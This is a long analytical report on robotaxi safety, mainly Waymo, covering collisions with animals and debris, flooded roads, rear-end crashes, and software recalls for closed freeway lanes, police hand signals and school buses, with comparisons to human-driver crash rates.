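Police don't hear about most of these collisions. The insurer State Farm (2025) estimated that US drivers made 1.7 million claims for animal collisions between July 2024 and June 2025, about five times the police count for 2023. Deer accounted for more than 1.1 million of the claims.

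IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) lists 210 deaths in animal collisions in 2024, up from 89 in 1975. Hitting the animal was the most harmful event in 63% of the 2024 deaths, and in the rest it was something else, such as the vehicle rolling over or hitting a tree. An older study, *Characteristics of vehicle-animal crashes in which vehicle occupants are killed*, attributed most deaths to later impacts. Classification could explain part of the disagreement, since a motorcyclist who hits a deer and dies on landing could fit either description. Either way, many people die because of what their vehicle does after it hits the animal.

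Debris is a smaller problem. The AAA Foundation's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) estimates that debris contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year from 2018 to 2023. National databases don't identify debris reliably, so the researchers read 901 Michigan crash reports to find how often possible debris crashes really involved debris, then applied those rates nationwide. Tires and other vehicle parts were the most common debris, followed by lost cargo such as mattresses.

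Crashes that happened after a driver tried to avoid an object made up 11% of the debris crashes but 49% of the deaths. They were nearly eight times as likely to kill someone as crashes in which a vehicle and debris collided. This suggests that a driver's reaction to an object can be more dangerous than the object, though it doesn't prove that swerving is eight times as dangerous, because successful swerves don't appear in crash reports.

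### Why animals and debris are difficult

A dog or a piece of tire is small and close to the ground, so it reflects fewer laser pulses than a car and takes up fewer pixels in a camera image. This gives the software less information. The software also learns from examples, and a fleet encounters far more cars than deer, sofas or ladders. The software may detect an object without being able to tell whether it is a rock or an empty bag.

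An animal's path is also hard to predict, because animals don't follow traffic rules. A deer can stop in the lane or turn back, and another may follow it.

The car then has to decide what to do, and avoiding the object isn't always best. FOX Weather's *Animal versus car collision deaths spike in fall* reports State Farm's advice to slow down, but not to swerve if hitting the animal is inevitable. Even with sensors facing every way, a computer has to weigh harm to the animal against the risk to people. An emergency stop for an empty bag could cause a needless crash.

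Detection tests need to measure both missed hazards and false alarms. The AAA Foundation mentions a 2022 system by Ramaiah and Kundu that used paired cameras to identify small, stationary debris with 90% accuracy. That figure alone isn't enough to tell how often a car using the system would brake for nothing. A car passes many harmless objects for every dangerous one, so even a low rate of false alarms could cause a lot of unnecessary braking.

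Darkness makes detection harder for people, and the older study of fatal animal crashes found that they happened mainly in the evening or at night. Several sensors can help:

- Lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't depend on headlights or street lamps.
- Radar also works in the dark and measures how fast an object is approaching, though a small animal reflects it more weakly than a car does.
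- A thermal camera detects heat, which makes a warm deer stand out against a cool roadside. It helps less with a ladder that is the same temperature as the road.

Seeing a deer earlier is especially useful at high speed. At 55 mph, with the braking rate used earlier in this report, a driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds needs about 56 meters to stop, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 80. If a deer becomes visible 60 meters ahead, the quicker driver stops in time and the slower one hits it at about 37 mph. If a sensor detects the deer at 100 meters, both can stop in time.

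### A dog, a cat and an unidentified animal

In December 2025, a dog entered the road in front of a driverless Waymo in Phoenix. The Waymo braked and moved into the right lane, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and describes only this one as involving an animal.

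The article classifies the fault as mixed or unclear because the Waymo may have braked suddenly. Many people would also brake hard for a dog, so the crash isn't clear evidence of a computer error. A count by crash type would record it as a rear-end crash, so anyone looking for animal hazards only among single-vehicle crashes would miss it.

Two months earlier, a Waymo had killed a cat in San Francisco. Waymo's injury figures cover only people, so they would leave out the cat's death. A car could get worse at avoiding small animals without any change in its published safety record.

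In the third case, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit an animal at 27 mph in September 2025. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* reports that the car carried a safety monitor who could intervene. Tesla redacted its description of the crash, so the public record doesn't show what the animal was, when the car detected it or whether the monitor reacted.

Electrek puts the Tesla fleet's total at about 500,000 miles by November 2025. State Farm's estimate implies about one animal claim per 1.9 million miles of US driving, so one collision in 500,000 miles is a higher rate than we would expect from human drivers. But a single collision could easily be bad luck, and people don't file a claim every time they hit a small animal.

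### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept the car into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

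The sensors had worked, at least partly. The failure came afterwards, when the system slowed the car for the water but didn't stop it, so better lidar wouldn't necessarily have helped.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when they could drive. On the day of the incident, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. When it filed the recall, it was still developing a final remedy.

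This kind of restriction works only if Waymo knows about the risk in time. On May 20, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Claims Journal (2026) reported that it reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any of the alerts about possible flash flooding that Waymo uses to plan its response. The next day, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio was already offline, according to The Next Web.

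The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) also reported a passenger's account of getting stuck in water three times on one ride in the city. The car first entered a flooded church parking lot while trying to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes, then got out on its own. It later got stuck again under a bridge. If the account is accurate, the problem wasn't limited to one unusual road in San Antonio.

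Weather alerts also can't warn of a burst water main. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding that wasn't caused by weather.

By November, at least one car was making the opposite mistake. A Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Stopping was safer for the car than driving into deep water, but it worsened the traffic jam. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026) and paused service in San Francisco again on November 23 because of expected rain and unusually high tides (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026).

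Keeping cars off dangerous roads is a legitimate way to prevent crashes, but it doesn't make the cars better at handling the hazard. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that Waymo took a similar approach after its cars entered closed freeway lanes. People also drive into floodwater, so the flooding cases don't establish that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at avoiding it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many flooded roads each encountered.

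Pausing in storms could also make Waymo's crash record look better than it should, because the human benchmark includes people who keep driving. The effect is probably small. About 9% of US injury crashes in 2023 happened in rain, according to NHTSA. Removing all of those crashes from the human total, but none of the miles, would only reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 82% to about 80%.

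### What the injury figures can tell us

Waymo's cars had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected, which is good evidence that they rarely run off the road or hit fixed objects. It also suggests that they don't often swerve into a tree or pole to avoid something, which is one way that animals and debris lead to deaths.

But the comparison doesn't measure how well the cars handle hazards, because many human drivers have single-vehicle crashes for other reasons. IIHS reports that 42% of drivers killed in fixed-object crashes in 2024 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Self-driving cars would avoid many single-vehicle crashes by eliminating drunk driving, even if they were no better than people at spotting deer.

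Very few of the 72 expected crashes are likely to have involved animals. *First Harmful Event of Crashes and Injuries by Severity 2024*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), includes about 129,000 urban crashes with a death or a suspected or possible injury. Only 149 of them, or 0.12%, began with a vehicle hitting an animal. If the same share applied to all 1,024 injury crashes expected over Waymo's mileage, about one would involve an animal. At the national rate per mile, which includes rural roads, only three or four would. Debris would have injured fewer than one person over that distance at the national rate.

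Waymo's cars are unlikely to be far worse than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes with animals. If they were ten times as likely to have one, we would expect about 12 such crashes. Waymo had only two single-vehicle injury crashes of any kind, though a case like the Phoenix dog would be counted in a different category. We could not detect a smaller difference from these numbers, such as Waymo's cars being twice as good or twice as bad as people.

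Some failures also don't show up in injury counts because the car was empty. The car that ended up in the creek had nobody inside, so nobody was hurt, but the same decision could have killed a passenger.

### Rural roads

Robotaxis in cities encounter few deer. In Texas, 85% of animal crashes in 2024 happened in rural areas, as did 18 of the 19 deaths. Animals were involved in 3.7% of rural crashes and about 0.25% of urban ones. In Wisconsin's Door and Green Lake counties, deer crashes made up 46% of all crashes in 2025, according to the state transport department, WisDOT.

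Waymo's overall advantage therefore can't be applied to rural roads. Much of it comes from intersections, and a car on a country road may go miles without reaching one. Most of the fatal animal crashes in the older study happened on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph. A car needs nearly four times as much distance to stop at 55 mph as at 25 mph.

A driverless car might still do very well in rural Wisconsin. It would never fall asleep, and lidar could detect an animal before a person would see it in the headlights. But it would meet far more animals than Waymo's cars do now, so a weakness in avoiding them that hardly affects the record in San Francisco could cause many crashes there.

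## When another car hits a driverless car from behind, whose failure is it?

It is usually the failure of the driver behind, who should have left enough room to stop. But a driverless car can make such a crash more likely by braking for no reason, or by stopping where a sensible driver would keep going. Waymo's cars may have contributed to between a tenth and two-fifths of their recent serious crashes, depending on how broadly we define contributing.

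### Two reviews of Waymo's serious crashes

The newsletter Understanding AI has twice reviewed the reports of driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The first review, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, covers 45 crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025. The second, which includes the Phoenix dog crash, covers 78 crashes from then until mid-March 2026.

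| What happened | 45 crashes (Feb–Aug 2025) | 78 crashes (Aug 2025–Mar 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 26 | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 5 | 12 |
| Other collisions with a moving Waymo | 6 | 12 |
| Nothing touched the Waymo | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear fault | 4 | 4 |
| No driving mistake (a lost wheel, doors opened into cyclists or scooters) | 4 | 0 |

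In half of the 48 more recent rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. It was moving in 13, yielding to someone in 6 and stopped for a passenger in 4. In the remaining crash, a fast car ran into a line of stopped vehicles. One of the six crashes in which the Waymo was yielding was fatal. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit the rear of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car.

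Understanding AI concluded that other drivers' mistakes caused the overwhelming majority of the 78 crashes. The four unclear cases were the dog, the child in Santa Monica, a teenager who climbed out of a moving Waymo in Arizona, and a cyclist in Palo Alto. The cyclist rode into a crosswalk against a red light and hit a Waymo that had stopped there to yield. If the Waymo had kept moving, they might have missed each other.

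The categories involve some judgment. In two of the earlier review's unclear cases, a truck scraped a Waymo that was waiting on a narrow street. The later review lists two similar sideswipes among the crashes in which someone else hit a stopped car.

Both reviews also rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote. These may accurately describe what the vehicles did but leave out why the Waymo stopped.

### When stopping was the mistake

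On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. The car wasn't qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right lane about 30 meters past the on-ramp, where there was no shoulder. Two buses and two cars drove around it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in it complained of back pain.

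Nothing touched the Waymo, but Understanding AI treats the stop as one of Waymo's clearest errors. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (filed under the Standing General Order) includes the distance, the lack of a shoulder and the exact waiting time, but it gives no reason for the stop and doesn't mention the routing error. It also lists the car as within its operating domain.

In March 2026 a passenger in Miami posted on Reddit about a similar stop. Construction had led the Waymo to the edge of its service area, where it braked abruptly and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. Several cars had to swerve around it, but nobody crashed.

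Waymo's cars may also have braked for things that weren't there. In one of the 78 crashes, a vehicle hit a Waymo that had stopped after detecting a "potential nearby emergency vehicle". In another, the Waymo pulled forward but soon stopped again with its hazard lights flashing, and Waymo didn't explain why.

A pause for a siren can be reasonable, though. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a different collision describes an emergency vehicle crossing a junction with its lights on. When the signal turned green, the Waymo moved forward, detected a siren and paused, as many careful people would have. It had begun to move again when the car behind hit it.

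A driverless car can also surprise the driver behind by braking for a real hazard. In Phoenix in May 2025, a Waymo braked for a cat but still hit it, and several cars then ran into the Waymo and one another. The Waymo might have been able to brake more gently if it had detected the cat sooner, but the crash report doesn't contain enough information to tell.

### Three ways to assign the failure

Traffic law usually presumes that the rear driver was following too closely or not paying attention, which is reasonable because the rear driver controls the gap. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported a typical case from August, in which a driver who hit a Waymo yielding to a pedestrian was cited for following too closely. But the presumption doesn't excuse a driver who stops somewhere illegal, and at least one Waymo was in a no-stopping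 zone when another vehicle hit it.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that such a crash can be judged by whether the stop was lawful or by asking "would a taxi stop here?" The taxi test is more forgiving of illegal stops, because taxis often make them to let people out and other drivers expect it, but it is stricter about odd behavior that breaks no rule. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith applies a similar standard to cars that wait for remote help. He thinks that if a car would simply pause in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, its system is arguably Level 3, not Level 4.

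A third test is whether the crash would have happened with an ordinary car in the same place. The test works well when the Waymo was waiting at a red light, since any car there would have been hit. It is harder to apply when the Waymo was moving, because we have to guess what a human driver in its place and the driver behind would have done.

Waymo has a method for making that guess. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) used it to estimate what would have happened if safety drivers hadn't taken over from the software. The researchers simulated the Waymo's new path and checked whether it overlapped with the recorded path of the vehicle behind. If it did, they replaced the recording with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, because a real driver would have reacted to the Waymo slowing down. Each simulation used a single modeled response,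 although real drivers' reaction times vary. To test a rear-end crash this way, researchers would also put a model of a human driver in the Waymo's place, and the result could depend on how attentive they assume the driver behind was.

The table applies the three tests to some of these cases. The entries are rough judgments, not legal findings.

| Where the Waymo was | Who broke the traffic rules? | Would a taxi have stopped? | Would an ordinary car have prevented the crash? |
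|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting at a red light | The rear driver | Yes | No |
| Yielding to a pedestrian | The rear driver | Yes | Probably not |
| Pausing at a green light for a siren | Probably the rear driver | Perhaps | Unclear |
| In a no-stopping zone | Possibly both | Often | Only if its driver had obeyed the sign |
| On US 101 past the on-ramp | Probably both | No | Almost certainly |

### Do automated cars brake less predictably than people?

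Two companies have recalled their software because it braked hard unexpectedly. NHTSA investigated Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, from December 2022 to August 2024. It analyzed 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). Four of these crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) explains that its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist came up quickly from behind. The software sometimes mispredicted the path of the vehicle or cyclist, had less precise sensor data because it was so close, or reacted wrongly to something ahead. Cruise had given NHTSA data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. NHTSA still asked for a recall, so it was treating the braking as a defect even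 though a traffic court might blame the driver behind.

In March 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 258 vehicles for a similar problem. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reported that two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions after unexpected braking. One fault could make the car brake harder than necessary when a light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. Zoox had updated all its affected driverless vehicles by November 2024, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025).

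The recalls prove that the problem is real, but not that it is more common in driverless cars than among human drivers. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) compared test cars in California with people's own cars that had been fitted with cameras and sensors. Both counts included very minor contacts. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 for the human-driven cars.

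Much of that gap came from where the cars drove. On commercial streets, which resemble the test areas more closely, the human rate was 7.6. Goodall then separated moving cars from stopped ones:

| Hit from behind, per million miles | Test cars | Human-driven cars on commercial streets |
|---|---|---|
| While moving | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| While stopped | 8.9 | 1.8 |

If the test cars had mainly been braking too hard, we would expect the larger gap in the first row. Goodall concluded that when and where the cars stopped was a more plausible cause. But the cars had human supervisors, and the data end in March 2020. In the newer IIHS data, other vehicles hit driverless Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the difference could be due to chance.

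*Where ADS Crashes Differ* looked for signs of abrupt braking in newer data. Among the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. The ratio alone doesn't show whether driverless cars are better than human drivers at avoiding the vehicle ahead or worse at avoiding being hit from behind.

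*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compared how often the cars were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Because driverless cars weren't stationary more often, the paper treats the result as a sign that driving style wasn't distorting the ratio. The comparison is good evidence against unusual stops but weak evidence against sudden braking, because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when it is hit.

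In sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction, 65% of the driverless cars were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven cars. These percentages are consistent with two explanations: the driverless cars may have stopped to avoid trouble, or they may have caused it by stopping in awkward places.

Studies of ordinary traffic can help because they include encounters that don't end in a crash. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) estimated how hard cars needed to brake to avoid each other at junctions without traffic lights. Encounters between a Waymo and a human driver required about as much braking as those between two human drivers. Lyft's automated cars needed to brake harder when following human drivers. The study suggests that Waymo's driving style was easier for people to deal with, but warns that excessive caution can provoke aggressive driving.

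People may also drive differently around a robotaxi. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) used Waymo's public recordings and found that drivers cut in with a median gap of 7.6 meters in front of the automated car, about 2 meters less than in front of human-driven cars, and did so 37% faster. They may expect the robotaxi to give way, or they may have more room to cut in because it keeps a larger gap behind the car ahead. This complicates the third test, because the other driver might not have cut in the same way in front of an ordinary car.

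Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that Waymo's cars, once known for extreme caution, were driving more assertively in San Francisco. Rear-end crashes still made up 62% of the serious crashes in Understanding AI's later review, compared with 58% in the earlier one. Without mileage for the two periods, we can't tell from those shares whether rear-end crashes per mile rose or fell.

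### How much the choice of test matters

On a narrow count, Waymo may have made a mistake in 8 of the 78 crashes, or 10%. These are the four unclear cases, the US 101 crash, the two stops that may have been unnecessary and the stop in a no-stopping zone. A very broad count would come to about 33, or 42%. It would include the unclear cases and every crash in which the Waymo was moving or yielding when a vehicle hit it from behind, had stopped for a passenger or on a narrow street, or wasn't touched.

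We can apply both percentages to the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's own count. By the rough split from earlier, human drivers covering the same distance would have started about 520 injury crashes, and other people about 504.

| Share of Waymo's crashes counted as its own | Reduction in crashes started by the car | Reduction in crashes started by others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 67% |
| 42% | 85% | 79% |

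The broad count makes Waymo look worse at avoiding its own mistakes and better at coping with other people's. It is also stricter on Waymo than on human drivers, even though they too stop for passengers and brake for no reason. Even so, Waymo does much better than human drivers on both measures.

The total reduction is 82% in both rows. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total already includes any extra rear-end crashes its cars help cause. Fault still matters for deciding who pays and what engineers should fix.

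That reply has one gap, which is that Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as the one on US 101. Only 2 of the 78 crashes were of this kind. Adding the same proportion to Waymo's injury total would raise it from 183 to about 188, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

Waymo may never learn of some of these crashes. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) on another San Francisco crash describes a Waymo car that stopped in its lane to wait for a gap in the turn lane. Two vehicles stopped behind it, and a third hit the second. Waymo reported the crash after learning of an allegation that its car had contributed. If nobody connects a crash like this to Waymo's car, it may go unreported. But it would take about 840 missing injury crashes to erase Waymo's advantage.

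## What errors does the system itself make?

Waymo's cars have the most trouble when the usual rules of the road change, such as when a freeway lane is closed or a school bus is letting children off. The sensors often detect what matters, but the software chooses the wrong response. These errors have caused few known injuries so far, but some have put cars where a collision could easily kill someone. In two cases, the incidents continued after Waymo had installed a fix.

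### Closed freeway lanes

A construction crew can close a freeway lane overnight with signs and cones. Until someone updates the car's map, the car has to detect the closure from them.

On April 11, 2026, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June, gives two possible causes. The software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

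The second cause is how driving software chooses a path. It compares several options and penalizes each for its risks. Suppose a truck is merging into the car's lane. The car can brake hard and stay in the lane, or drive through a gap between two cones onto an empty stretch of road. If the penalty for getting close to the truck is too high, or the penalty for crossing a line of cones is too low, the software chooses the gap.

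That example is invented, but a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars gave a similar account. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the passenger, Elliot Slade, as saying that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the incidents in each area, then recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25, and finished updating the fleet by June 29.

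The problem returned after the fix. According to Rivers, Waymo's next recall listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes two events that led the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to act. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a "traffic break".

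In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This gives crews time to clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around the patrol cars, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

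On November 11 the DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off California's freeways. After the order became public on November 17, Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed the new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

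### Why California called this an "imminent hazard"

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The DMV objected that the cars kept entering places where, its spokesperson told reporters, "construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

This is especially dangerous at high speed. With the braking rate used earlier in this report and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a car going 65 mph needs about 75 meters to stop, compared with 14.5 meters at 25 mph. A worker who steps out from behind a parked truck could easily be closer than 75 meters, and an impact at freeway speed would probably be fatal.

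Eleven incidents without a collision are also too few to show that the risk is low. If each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. The real risk is probably much lower, but even a small risk matters when incidents are this frequent. Eleven in 40 days is about 100 a year, so if 1% led to a collision, there would be about one collision a year.

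Human drivers also enter closed lanes. To find out whether Waymo's cars do it more often, researchers would need the number of incidents per freeway mile for both. The DMV could reasonably act without that comparison because Waymo's cars were still entering construction zones after the company had tried to fix the problem.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't settle the matter either, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The DMV wants evidence that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. It hasn't given a date for lifting the restriction.

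### Police hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on November 19 for intersections where an officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Unlike the closed-lane incidents, this problem had led to a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

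Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software apparently stopped responding to the officer's signal to wait when it could no longer detect the officer. Most people would assume the officer still wanted them to wait after a bus drove between them. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Hogan expects many more problems like this, because drivers constantly improvise with gestures and eye contact. For example, someone who isn't a police officer might wave a car through a red light, or an officer might direct a robotaxi onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Engineers can prepare the software for some of these cases, but they won't think of all of them.

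Hogan also doubts that the Waymo at the traffic break would have caused much harm, because these cars are so good at avoiding obstacles. He may be right about obstacles the car can detect from a distance, but his argument is weaker for a worker hidden behind a truck.

### School buses

Drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the fall of 2025, some Waymos slowed or stopped for these buses but then drove on too soon.

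NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another report that Waymo filed, explains the mistake. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software update changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The system could then wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, causing the car to move off. The feature makes sense when a city bus needs to pull out, but here it overrode the more important rule to stay stopped.

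In the first known case, on September 22, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph and then drove on while a school bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo linked 12 citations between September 25 and November 14 to the same error. None of the incidents involved a collision. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed software that no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles.

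Waymo pointed out that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That reduces the risk, but a child can walk out from in front of a bus with very little warning and, as in Santa Monica, a quick reaction isn't always enough.

It's unclear whether the fix worked. In November 2026 NHTSA began a new review covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car.

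The number of incidents after the fix doesn't prove that it failed, because that period was much longer than the roughly two months when the faulty software was in wide use. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 10 a month to 3. Even so, a fix that fully worked should have prevented nearly all incidents with this cause. NHTSA is trying to determine what caused the later ones.

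*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported that schools had recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging but weak evidence, partly because the period included the summer, when schools were closed.

Citations also depend on enforcement. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, driverless cars in California were exempt from traffic tickets until July 2026, when new rules allowed police to send the companies "notices of noncompliance". Violations per school day, recorded by cameras on the buses, would be a better test of the fix.

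### Objects that the software misjudged

Waymo's earlier recalls were mostly for low-speed collisions. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward at an angle, so it stuck out into another lane. Waymo's software wrongly predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it was facing. Nobody was hurt, and the company recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024.

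In May 2024 an empty Waymo drove into a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at about 8 mph. The pole stood at the edge of the driving surface, with no curb in between. The software had given the pole too low a "damage score", underestimating how bad hitting it would be. Waymo raised the score, added the hard edge of the alley to its maps and recalled 672 vehicles.

The third of these recalls, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles and addressed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's cars had hit such barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024, without injuring anyone. Thin barriers can be hard for a computer to recognize because its sensors detect the open road behind them. But NHTSA had started investigating partly because the cars were hitting clearly visible objects that a competent driver would avoid.

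A much worse failure of this kind happened in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a human safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the system detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each switch, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

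In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car was traveling at about 43 mph when it first detected her from roughly 100 meters away, more than twice the distance it needed to stop. But Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had turned off the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticized Uber's weak safety practices.

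The car in Uber's 2018 crash was a prototype, so the crash isn't good evidence of how today's robotaxis perform. But it does show that detecting a person is of little use if the software can't predict where that person will go.

### What the car does after a crash

After a crash, a human driver can get out and check whether anyone is trapped before moving the car. A driverless car has to rely on its sensors and remote staff, and it can make injuries worse by moving or by staying where it is.

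In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over after a minor side collision can be sensible because it gets the car out of traffic, but it was disastrous with someone under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed the software so that its cars would stay still after similar crashes. The company lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly.

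Waymo's cars have made the opposite mistake. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo going 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but was still going 4 mph when it ran over the teenager's right foot. It stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off, but the foot wasn't broken.

Understanding AI says it is unclear whether Waymo could have avoided running over the foot, but that the car definitely shouldn't have stayed there. The newsletter suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise dragging in San Francisco. This is speculation, but it would explain why the car stayed. A rule to stay still would have prevented that dragging, but it is the wrong rule when a wheel is on someone's foot.

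A better rule would depend on where the injured person is, which may be hard to determine from sensors alone. Remote staff can help by talking to people at the scene. The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. That worked well for a girl who was no longer in front of the car, but someone trapped under a wheel needs help much faster than the eight minutes it took in Scottsdale.

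Crash statistics can also miss mistakes the automated car makes after the first impact. If another driver causes that impact, a coder may record that driver as the primary contributor, even if the automated car then causes some of the worst injuries. The Cruise crash would count as one crash no matter how far the car dragged the woman.

### Wheels and doors

A robotaxi can also crash because a part breaks. On May 31, 2025, the front left wheel came off a Waymo in Austin. The car skidded to a stop, and its passenger had a minor injury. Understanding AI called this arguably the clearest case of Waymo being at fault among the 45 serious crashes it reviewed from that period, although the driving software had done nothing wrong.

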